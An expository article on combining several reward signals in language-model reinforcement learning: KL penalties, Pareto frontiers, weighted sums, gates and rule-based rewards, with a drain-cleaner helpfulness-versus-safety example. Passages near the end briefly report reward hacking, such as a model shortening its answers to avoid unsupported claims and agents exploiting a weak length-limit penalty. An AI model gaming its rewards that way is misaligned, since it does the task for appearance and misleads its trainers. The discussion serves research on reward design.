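# Combining several reward signals in training and choosing among Pareto-optimal policies

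## Several rewards for one model: definitions and a worked example

A large language model produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a learned probability distribution. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, and in later stages they train it to answer in ways that people find useful. Many of those later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a procedure gives each answer a numerical score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers have several kinds of reward, because an answer can be useful but unsafe, and because the people who judge answers disagree. When the rewards conflict, no model gets the best score on all of them. Instead, there is a range of models, each better than its neighbours on one reward and worse on another, and someone has to pick one, either directly or with a formula.

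### Training on one reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's question. They then collect human comparisons of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. In the last step, the language model samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The cycle repeats with the adjusted model.

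In this setting, researchers call the language model a *policy*, a rule π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning generally deals with long chains of actions, but Lambert points out that the language-model case is usually simpler, because one prompt and one complete response make up an episode and the model receives its reward once, for the whole response.

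Maximizing the reward alone tends to go wrong. A reward model is reliable only for texts like those it learned from, and a policy can drift to texts that score well and read badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a cost for moving away from the model they had started with. The objective then becomes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

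where r(x, y) is the reward, E is the average over training prompts and over the responses that π gives to them, and π₀ is the *reference policy*, the model as it was before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses of π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β sets the price of that distance. The whole second term is the *KL penalty*.

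Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the output and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, the labelers judged only style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The right β is not obvious in advance. Training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, so for some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance. Some recent developers drop the penalty, which is the same as setting β = 0. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples.

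Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, which is harmless here but causes problems later. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the difference between two responses' rewards represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change those differences, so the developers had to set the zero point by convention. Two rewards learned from separate sets of comparisons therefore have no common zero, and the data don't determine how much of one is worth a unit of the other.

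### Replacing the number by a vector

Suppose now that there are n *reward signals*, each a number that scores a response on one objective or by one group's standards. Their list is the *reward vector* of the response:

r(x, y) = (r₁(x, y), r₂(x, y), …, rₙ(x, y))

A policy π also has a reward vector, V(π), which lists the average of each reward over the responses that π gives. The KL penalty is unchanged. But maximizing the reward is no longer well defined, because vectors have no single order from worst to best.

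The most familiar source of several rewards is a set of separate objectives. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) collected one set of human comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A model trained mainly to judge one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Unrelated qualities would have given roughly chance accuracy, so the labels must have pointed in opposite directions on many of the test pairs. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked the same two responses by each criterion independently. For a prompt about how to become a serial killer, the fuller and better organized reply wins on helpfulness and loses on harmlessness. If the annotators had given one overall ranking, they would have had to weigh the criteria themselves, and the data would not show how they did it.

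The conflict persists in better models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on both objectives did not consistently come close to the models trained on only one. However, the objectives do not conflict on every prompt. On adversarial tests of helpfulness, which penalize replies that only look helpful, the reward model trained for harmlessness did better than the one trained for helpfulness.

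Other rewards come from rules that a program can check. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), programs commonly check style, consistency and length, as well as mathematics and code, where they compare the answer with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model marks one by one. These rules need no human rater, but someone still has to decide how many points each is worth. In *GDPO*, a study from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 to train a model to call external tools. If the two rewards are simply added, correctness can change the total by six times as much as format can.

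Raters are the remaining source of multiple rewards. InstructGPT's training labelers, drawn from a team of about 40 contractors, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A single reward model fitted to all of them combines their conflicting judgements, and the result may not be neutral. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favour the opinions of some sociodemographic groups over those of others. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found that changing either who gave the feedback or how disagreements were aggregated changed the trained models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) keeps the judgements separate by fitting a reward function for each annotator. Each function is a weighted combination of a few shared functions, and together the annotators' rewards form a vector. A coarser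 version uses one reward per *rater group*, meaning people whose judgements are similar enough for one reward signal to model them.

The same mathematics covers objectives and groups because it doesn't depend on what each component of the reward vector represents. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, apply the same formulas to a server's power use and speed and to a staff schedule in which each of the three rewards is the negative of one employee's toxic dose. The ethical questions differ, however. When a model gives up some helpfulness for safety, the same user may bear the loss and enjoy the gain. When it gives up one group's reward for another's, some people lose so that others gain. It is then fair to ask whether a small group should count as much as a large one, or whether every group has a claim to some minimum, which an objective such as brevity does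 not have. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, add that a single reward that secures fair outcomes for several participants may be hard or impossible to design.

### Five responses to one prompt

In this example, a user asks a model how to make a strong drain cleaner at home. The model can give five responses, and two reward signals score each one from 0 to 1.

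| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B, detailed answer | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C, careful answer | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D, refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| E, vague answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose each of five policies always gives a single response, so its reward vector is the one in the table. One policy *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. C dominates E because it scores higher on both helpfulness (0.6 against 0.4) and safety (0.7 against 0.4). B does not dominate E because it is less safe (0.3 against 0.4). A and D do not dominate E either, because each scores zero on a reward where E scores 0.4.

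None of the other four responses dominates another. From A to D, helpfulness falls at every step (1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.0) and safety rises at every step (0.0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0), so in any pair, each response is better on one reward. E does not dominate any of them either. If these five policies were the only ones available, the *frontier*, or set of undominated policies, would be A, B, C and D. Economists call such policies Pareto-optimal. A real model can also mix responses by giving each some probability, which enlarges the set of policies to compare.

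Dominance is useful because people can apply it without agreeing on how much each reward matters. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, show that any scoring formula that rises whenever one reward rises and the others stay the same must rank a policy above those it dominates. Someone who cares mostly about safety and someone who cares mostly about helpfulness can therefore both rule out E. Neither A nor D dominates the other, and the same is true of B and C, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

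### Combining rewards and choosing policies

An *aggregation rule* is a formula or procedure that turns several rewards into one training signal or one ranking. A *selection rule* picks one policy from the Pareto frontier. The same formula can serve as either, depending on when it is applied.

The commonest aggregation rule is the *weighted sum*, or linear scalarization, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the training objective for it in a form that, with the KL penalty as the cost of leaving the reference policy, becomes

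J(π) = w₁ · E[r₁] + … + wₙ · E[rₙ] − β · KL(π, π₀)

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is a working example, a method for training research agents that write reports: a rubric score for the report's content has weight 0.5, format and citation quality 0.2 each, and the use of the search tool 0.1.

With equal weights on helpfulness and safety, the five responses score 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40, so C scores highest. How far training moves the policy toward C depends on β. Suppose the reference policy gives each response probability 0.2, for an average score of 0.52. A policy that always answers C has a divergence of log 5, about 1.61, from the reference. After subtracting β times this divergence as a penalty, its score is 0.57 at β = 0.05, which is better than the reference policy's 0.52, but 0.49 at β = 0.1, which is worse. At either value, the best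 policy gives C more probability than the reference does and still gives some to every other response.

Whether one policy is enough depends on when someone can supply the weights, if anyone can. Roijers and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the weights are known before training, one policy is enough. If they will be known only afterwards, as when a transport planner must wait for the day's price of pollution credits, it makes sense to compute a set of policies in advance and pick the best one once the price is known. Sometimes nobody can ever state the weights, for instance because the decision belongs to a committee whose members want different things. People then inspect the finished policies and choose among them directly. Roijers and colleagues think this is the more natural way to decide, because picking from actual alternatives is easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs.

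Hayes and colleagues argue against fixing weights in advance. An engineer who does so is guessing at the resulting behaviour and making a decision that belongs to someone else, such as a government in the case of a reservoir that must both supply water and prevent floods. The guess is hard because outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights. In the five-response example, without a KL penalty, a helpfulness weight of 0.6 makes C the best single response, with 0.64 against 0.60 for A. At a weight of 0.7, A is best, with 0.70 against 0.63 for C. Raising the weight by 0.1 therefore lowers safety from 0.7 to zero. Hayes and colleagues also cite a real example, wet clutch control. A first study using a single combined reward reached acceptable results, and a later one that tried several ways of combining speed and smoothness found better policies.

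InstructGPT is an example of making the choice early and without explicit weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because the developers really cared about those two. Prioritizing them in training as well would have required design decisions that the developers left for later work.

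Lee, Cho and Park (2026), however, note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the direct way to offer a choice after training requires a separate training run and a separate copy of the model for every weight vector. For a large model, this is too expensive beyond a handful of settings, which is the main reason developers of language models still fix weights first.

### Scoring each response or scoring the averages

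A formula u that combines several rewards can be applied before or after averaging over responses. Applying it to each response and then averaging the results gives E[u(r)], known as *expected scalarised returns*. Averaging each reward first and then applying the formula to the averages gives u(E[r]), known as *scalarised expected returns*. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient, who undergoes a treatment once and cares about that one outcome, and a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average speed and power use.

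Combining the scores before or after averaging gives the same result for a weighted sum, but can give different results for other formulas. Let u be the lower of the two scores, and suppose a policy answers the drain-cleaner question with A half of the time and with D the other half. Each answer scores 0 on one of the two rewards, so the per-response value is 0. Both scores average 0.5, so the value of the averages is 0.5.

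### Where the methods come from

Pareto's notion of dominance dates from 1896. It has been applied to Markov decision processes, which model decisions made step by step, since at least White's work in 1982. Roijers and colleagues later classified a scattered literature by who knows the weights, when they know them and what form the scoring formula takes. Training on human judgements developed separately. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using human comparisons of short stretches of play, and two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, with one reward and the KL penalty. Researchers then combined the two lines of work by replacing the single reward with a weighted sum of several. Lee and colleagues call this method multi-objective RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and it trains one model per weight vector.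 Much of the work since 2023 has aimed to avoid training a separate model for each vector, at first by merging a few models that each specialize in one objective, and more recently by training a single model that takes the desired weights in its prompt.

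## The shape of the set of achievable rewards

If a model answers the drain-cleaner question with A half the time and C half the time, its average reward vector is (0.8, 0.35). Response B scores (0.8, 0.3), so the mixture dominates B, although no single response does. The frontier therefore depends on whether policies may randomize. Language models normally do, since they sample their responses. The set of average reward vectors that randomized policies can achieve has a simple shape, which largely determines whether a weighted sum can find every undominated policy.

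### Occupancy measures

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state. For a language model that answers separate prompts, a state is a prompt and an action is a complete response. If prompt x makes up a share d(x) of all prompts, the occupancy measure is

μ(x, y) = d(x) · π(y|x)

and the average of reward i is

Vᵢ(π) = Σ μ(x, y) · rᵢ(x, y)

summed over all prompts and responses. The rewards are constants here, so Vᵢ is linear in μ. A half-and-half mixture of two occupancy measures has, on every reward, the average of their two values.

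In longer decision problems, the policy's actions also influence which state comes next. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) studies systems that run indefinitely and replaces d(x) with the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses a discounted version in which later steps count for less. Average reward is still linear in the occupancy measure but no longer linear in the action probabilities, because changing the action probabilities in one state changes how often the system visits the others.

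Suppose two policies differ in one state, which the first visits half the time and the second a quarter of the time. According to Luo and Pappas's formula, a policy that chooses between their actions at random on each visit must take the first policy's action with probability two thirds to get a reward vector midway between theirs. This is because the first policy returns to the state sooner, so each choice of its action accounts for less time. A model that answers unrelated prompts doesn't need this adjustment, since its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

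### Why the set is a polytope

Occupancy measures satisfy linear conditions. No entry is negative, and the entries for each prompt x add up to d(x). (When actions affect later states, the system must also enter each state as often as it leaves it.) Conversely, any table that meets these conditions is the occupancy measure of some policy, because dividing each entry by its prompt's total gives the probabilities π(y|x). With finitely many prompts and responses, the set of occupancy measures is a *convex polytope*, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon without dents. It has corners, edges and a volume, which matters for some methods of voting over policies.

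A corner of the polytope is a point that is not a mixture of two other points in it. Every deterministic policy is a corner. Such a policy always gives the same response to the same prompt, so its occupancy measure is zero for all other responses. A mixture of two non-negative numbers is zero only when both numbers are, so any two occupancy measures that mix to this one must have zeros in the same places, which makes them identical to it. A policy that randomizes on some prompt is a mixture of two different policies, so it is not a corner.

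Neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. The edge between them contains only points that no other corners can produce. If two deterministic policies give different responses to two prompts, swapping their responses to one of these prompts creates two hybrid policies. An equal mixture of the hybrids has the same occupancy measure as an equal mixture of the original policies, so the line between the originals is not an edge. Luo and Pappas prove the same result when actions affect later states, by counting how many of the linear conditions hold with equality at both corners.

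Averaging the rewards maps this polytope linearly into reward space, and the image is also a convex polytope. Every corner of the image comes from a deterministic policy, but some deterministic policies map to its interior. In the drain-cleaner example, the image is a quadrilateral with corners A, C, D and E, and B lies inside it. C dominates E, which is on the low-reward side. The frontier consists of the segments from A to C and from C to D.

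A second prompt shows the one-state property at work. Let half of the users ask instead how to destroy a wasps' nest, and let the model have two possible replies, F with scores (0.9, 0.2) and G with scores (0.5, 0.8). The corners of the frontier are then:

| Responses to the two prompts | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A and F | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| C and F | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| C and G | 0.55 | 0.75 |
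| D and G | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Each row changes one response from the row above, and the changes are ordered from the highest exchange rate to the lowest. Replacing A with C gains 1.75 units of safety per unit of helpfulness lost, replacing F with G gains 1.5, and replacing C with D gains 0.5.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) states the one-state property for reward vectors, but adds "almost surely" because two exchange rates can coincide. If both prompts had the five original responses, for example, a single straight edge would connect the policies "A to both" and "C to both", which differ in two states. Such coincidences have probability zero when rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously. Luo and Pappas's version is about occupancy measures, so it needs no exception.

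### Computing the frontier exactly

Because the policies at neighbouring corners differ in one state, an algorithm can move along the frontier from corner to corner. Li and colleagues find the first corner by solving an ordinary problem with a single reward, a weighted sum with arbitrary positive weights. They then evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from it in one state, discard the dominated ones, and compute the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing the given points) of the rest and the current corner. They prove that this small hull and the full polytope have the same frontier faces at the current corner. The algorithm keeps these faces, moves to their other corners and repeats until it finds no new corners. An earlier method, Optimistic Linear Support, must solve a new optimization problem at every step.

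Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on problems with three rewards, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, and it found every face of the frontier. A benchmark that examined all deterministic policies soon became impractical. With two rewards, joining neighbouring corners with straight lines completes the frontier, but with three, the corners alone aren't enough to complete it, because a corner can lie on a frontier edge while every two-dimensional face around it is off the frontier.

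Luo and Pappas apply their results to a sensor that must decide when to send an update to a distant receiver, trading estimation error against the number of transmissions. At each corner of the frontier, the sensor follows a threshold rule, transmitting once the receiver's last update reaches a certain age. The next corner uses a neighbouring threshold, so they can trace the frontier without solving any optimization problem.

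Neither method is practical for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 text pieces allows about 3 × 10²³ responses just five pieces long, and each is a potential neighbour. The geometry still applies, and it is relevant to the much simpler method that developers use.

### Which policies a weighted sum can find

With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, A scores w, B scores 0.3 + 0.5w, C scores 0.7 − 0.1w and D scores 1 − w. D is best when w is below 1/3, C is best between 1/3 and 7/11 (about 0.636), and A is best above that. B is never best. It comes closest at w = 7/11, where it scores 0.618 and A and C both score 0.636.

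An undominated policy is *supported* if it has the highest weighted sum of rewards for some set of weights, and *unsupported* otherwise. If the model must give a single fixed response, B is undominated but unsupported. If it can randomize, the mixture of A and C dominates B, and every undominated policy is supported. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives a short proof of this for two parties who share a machine that can choose a policy at random before it starts. The achievable set is convex, so at any point on its outer boundary, a straight line can touch the set without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

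Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that a dominated policy can tie for the maximum when a weight is zero. For instance, two actions with rewards (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7) tie when only the first reward counts. If all weights are positive, the maximizers are exactly the undominated randomized policies.

A supported policy can still be hard to obtain. The mixture at (0.8, 0.35) has the highest weighted sum only at w = 7/11, where A, C and all their mixtures score the same, so training could return any of them. At a slightly higher or lower weight, training returns A or C. Qiu and colleagues call this a lack of control. They prefer a nonlinear welfare function that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall of any reward from its best attainable value. Luo and Pappas's sensor has the same problem. In one setting, a single threshold rule is optimal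 for every transmission price between 108.7 and 178.1, so trying many prices in that range would find no new rule.

### Do weighted sums miss part of the frontier?

Work on language models often says that weighted sums of rewards miss parts of the Pareto frontier. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) states that fixed-weight sums provably fail on non-convex regions, where the frontier bends inward. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) treats this as a structural limit of current alignment methods. *ParetoHqD* (2025) reports that competing methods covered a narrow range of trade-offs in its experiments, and attributes this to weighted sums.

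The claim is correct for deterministic policies, as B shows. A model that always outputs the same text for a given prompt is one such policy. The gaps become small, however, when rewards are averaged over many similar prompts, because the model can give the full answer to some and the careful answer to the rest. The claim can also be correct for a limited class of models, since a network may be able to learn "always A" and "always C" without being able to represent a policy halfway between them.

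Some criteria that judge each response separately also favour policies that weighted sums miss. Suppose a response is worth its helpfulness if its safety is at least 0.25, and nothing otherwise. B is worth 0.8 and C 0.6. The mixture of A and C has better average rewards than B but is worth only 0.3, because half of its responses fail the safety test. This criterion therefore favours B, which no weighted sum of the original two rewards would select.

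The claim is false for the full set of randomized policies scored on average rewards. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* cites the surveys by Roijers and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues to support it, but both surveys make an exception for randomized policies. Roijers and colleagues note that computing the whole Pareto set is necessary only when policies must be deterministic and the scoring formula is nonlinear. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) apply the convexity argument directly to language models and conclude that weighted sums recover the entire frontier if the model can represent every distribution over responses.

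Language-model training mostly resembles this last case, since the model samples its responses and the usual objective scores its average rewards. Zhong and colleagues consider their assumption easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic for any particular network. However, a developer can produce a mixture by keeping two trained models and choosing one at random for each conversation. With two rewards, for any unsupported policy, some random choice between at most two supported policies does at least as well on both averages. A developer who is willing to run two models and can accept unpredictable behaviour therefore loses no average reward by missing the unsupported policies.

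Researchers still dispute whether training finds the supported policies. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) attributes the irregular results of weighted sums in a language-model task to the highly non-convex nature of neural-network training. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a convergence guarantee based on convexity does not carry over directly to neural policies. These are good reasons to doubt that an optimizer will reach the best policy for given weights, but the set of achievable rewards could still be convex. Jiang and colleagues point out that even a small decision problem can be non-convex in the action probabilities and convex in the occupancy measure.

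*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the optimizer affects coverage. It repeats the claim that weighted sums reach only convex regions, yet its method still uses linear weights and applies them later in the training update. On standard control benchmarks, this method found broader frontiers than earlier methods, so at least some of the coverage they lacked was due to training. Jumps between corners may also cause the narrow coverage in *ParetoHqD*, and they occur even on a perfectly convex frontier.

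The convex frontiers that Zhong and colleagues report are weaker evidence about the shape of the achievable set than they look, because exact maximizers of weighted sums always form a convex pattern, whatever other rewards are achievable between them. It would be more informative to search for a trained model that no random mixture of the weighted-sum models can match.

### The effect of the KL penalty

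The jumps between corners largely disappear once training includes the KL penalty. For one prompt, let s(y) = w·r(x, y) be the weighted sum of the rewards for response y, with w now the list of all weights. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π\* into the objective, which for any policy π then equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π\* and negative otherwise.

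Adding a constant to one reward multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which Z(x) cancels. Zhong and colleagues show that this also holds for constants that differ from prompt to prompt. The arbitrary zero point of a learned reward therefore doesn't affect the optimal policy for a weighted sum, but the reward's scale does, since doubling a reward has the same effect as doubling its weight.

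With a uniform reference policy, equal weights and β = 0.1, the formula gives C a probability of 52.7%, B 19.4%, A and D 11.8% each, and E 4.3%. Average helpfulness is about 0.607 and average safety about 0.562. If only rewards count, this policy is not on the frontier, because C mixed with a little A has the same helpfulness and a safety of about 0.69. But that mixture is much further from the reference policy, and no policy that is at least as close to the reference as π\* dominates it.

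The penalty also affects the convexity argument. A mixture's divergence from the reference policy is at most the average of its parts' divergences, so when the penalty is subtracted from each reward, the mixture scores at least as high as the average of its parts. Zhong and colleagues treat the two scores as equal in their proof, which is exact only without the penalty. Their conclusion still holds, because scoring above the average cannot make the frontier curve inward.

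Without the penalty, the objective is linear in the policy, so its maximum is at a corner and stays there as the weight changes, until another corner has a higher value. With the penalty, each weight has exactly one best policy, and its probabilities change continuously with the weight. The frontier becomes a smooth curve instead of a chain of straight segments. The following table compares the two cases for the drain-cleaner example.

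| Helpfulness weight | Best response without penalty | Averages at β = 0.1 | Distance from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | (0.030, 0.984) | – |
| 0.25 | D | (0.215, 0.875) | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | C | (0.607, 0.562) | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | A | (0.870, 0.201) | 0.45 |
| 1 | A | (0.969, 0.047) | 0.18 |

As β falls, the jumps gradually return. At β = 0.01 and equal weights, C has a probability above 99.99%. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that concentrating a model on one fixed weighting in this way makes it less flexible when the objectives are uncertain or change later.

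### Even weights and uneven steps

The last column of the table shows that equal steps in weight do not produce equal steps along the frontier. Jiang and colleagues derive the speed at which the solution moves as the weight w on the first reward changes. For a single prompt and two rewards it is

speed = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

where Var is the variance, under the current policy, of the difference between a response's two rewards. In the example, this variance is about 0.29 at equal weights, where the policy still gives substantial probability to both A and D. At either extreme it is about 0.04, because one response has most of the probability and a small change in weight has little effect. Jiang and colleagues measure distance with the penalty included in both objectives, while the table uses rewards alone, but the variance has the same influence on both.

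Their method, SURF, chooses weights to correct for this. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a policy for each, and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It uses these distances to estimate how far along the frontier each weight's policy falls. It then picks new weights that should make the distances equal and continues training from the existing policies. Each round blends the new estimate with the old one, because partly trained policies give noisy distances.

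On Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which an agent balances treasure value against travel time, the largest gap between neighbouring solutions was about 17 times the smallest with even weights and 1.45 times with SURF. Jiang and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the source. The ratio of the largest gap to the smallest fell from 5.9 with even weights to 2.9 with SURF, but its standard deviation under SURF was 5.4 because each evaluation used only 64 prompts and one unusual gap could change the result. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. The convergence theory covers two rewards, for which the frontier is a curve and the policies can be ordered by distance along it. With three rewards, the frontier is generally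 a surface, which has no such natural order.

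## Combining scores response by response: sums, gates and products

With a KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted sum raises or lowers each response's probability according to a single number, s(y). The derivation works for any other number computed from the reward vector, so a developer can replace the sum with another aggregation rule and leave the rest of training unchanged. Different rules favour different responses to the drain-cleaner question:

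| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 | C |
| Gate: helpfulness counts if safety is at least 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | B |
| Switch, prompt marked as risky | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.40 | D |
| Switch, prompt not marked | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | B |
| Product | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.16 | C |
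| Equal weights, helpfulness capped at 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 | C |

### Weighted sums and the spread of each reward

Rubrics usually end in a weighted sum. In the standard form that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes, a judge model marks each criterion sᵢ as 0 or 1, and the reward is

R = Σ wᵢ·sᵢ / (sum of the positive weights), limited to between 0 and 1

A criterion with a negative weight describes something to avoid. The weakness of a weighted sum is that easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for a warning not to mix drain cleaner with bleach and 1 point for each of six presentation criteria. An answer that meets all six presentation criteria but omits the warning scores 0.6, while one that includes the warning but meets only one presentation criterion scores 0.5.

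A sum also treats the criteria as unrelated, so an answer can earn points for explaining a calculation clearly even when the result is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of which criteria depend on which and uses it to adjust each criterion's score before adding the scores up.

Equal weights do not give rewards equal influence. Training favours one response over another according to the difference between their totals, and each reward contributes its weight times the difference between the scores it gives them. Suppose a safety grader's scores are compressed toward the middle of the scale, so that an original score of s becomes 0.4 + 0.2s. The grader still ranks the five responses in the same order, but with equal weights the totals are now 0.70 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.57 for C, so A, the full answer, scores highest.

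A reward's spread also varies from prompt to prompt. If every sampled answer to a harmless question is safe, the safety reward adds the same amount to each and has no influence. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives the rubric score a weight of 0.5 and the search reward a weight of 0.1. But if two reports differ by 0.05 on the rubric and by 1 on search, the rubric contributes 0.025 to the difference between their totals and search contributes 0.1. Rescaling the rewards at the start of training helps only temporarily, because a reward's spread shrinks as the model learns to satisfy it.

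Results from experiments with weights are therefore hard to generalize. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) adds three weighted terms to a basic safety reward. Weights of 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training unstable and lowered the final scores, while 1:1:1 gave the best safety results. This supports equal weights only for those three terms on their particular scales.

A reward's name also doesn't reliably predict the effect of its weight. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained tool-using agents on a weighted average of four scores: safe choice of tools, safe inputs to those tools, safe final responses, and helpfulness. Removing the score for final responses lowered measured safety by 12.0 points. Removing the score for tool inputs raised measured safety by 6.2 points and lowered tool-use accuracy by 3.8 points, so this "safety" score had mainly contributed to usefulness.

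### Fitting the weights to a ranking

OpenAI researchers avoided choosing weights by hand. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained on helpfulness alone and added a score for following safety rules:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢ·φᵢ

Most of the features φᵢ are a grader model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy.

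To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, with a known order of quality. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a good refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. They then minimized the average of

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

over pairs of responses. This *hinge loss* is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Because the total includes the helpfulness reward model, the fitted weights take its scale into account.

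The margin of 1 has a scale too. In the drain-cleaner example, with weight 1 on helpfulness and weight w on safety, C ranks first for any w between 0.57 and 2. But if the training pairs only show C preferred to each of the other responses, the hinge loss is lowest at w = 3, where the refusal D scores 3.0 and C scores 2.7, because the differences in helpfulness are too small for a margin of 1. Mu and colleagues guarded against such failures by checking the total reward's ranking on separate test data before training the policy, and changing the features or the fitting method if necessary.

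In human evaluations, the resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and unnecessary refusals in 97.0%. On the same two measures, a model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7%, and one trained only for helpfulness scored 93.6% and 98.1%. None of the three dominates another. Mu and colleagues ranked their model first by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which favours balanced results. A developer who could tolerate no unsafe content would have preferred the model trained on human labels.

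### Gates

A gate prevents one score from making up for another by letting a reward count only when a condition holds:

R = helpfulness if safety ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies this idea to a weighted sum. The sum becomes zero if the response fails any essential criterion, or if it meets two or more essential criteria only partially. A further gate removes the reward if the response contains repetition loops or mixes languages. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary score by a series of pass-or-fail checks for known ways of gaming the reward, so one violation reduces the score to zero.

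Once a response passes the threshold, extra safety doesn't raise its score. With t = 0.25, B scores higher than C although C is much safer. If t rises just above B's safety score of 0.3, B's gated score falls from 0.8 to zero and C scores higher. An error of a few hundredths in the safety score can have the same effect. When every sampled response fails the condition, all of them score zero, and training gets no information about which came closest to passing.

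Some gates give a fixed penalty instead of zero, and a penalty that is too small can make failing the gate score higher than passing it. Loye and colleagues give −0.5 to an agent that reaches its length limit before finishing. An agent that finishes gets a rubric score between −1 and 1, with a further deduction of 0.6 if it leaves out its reasoning. An agent that would score −0.8 by finishing therefore scores higher by reaching the limit. A penalty below the lowest possible score would remove this incentive.

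The condition can also leave a loophole. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes early runs that rewarded a model only for making statements supported by evidence. Its responses became much shorter within a few training steps, because an answer with fewer sentences has fewer unsupported ones. The final method gives a fixed penalty to answers that are too short to judge, but an answer just above the minimum length still passes.

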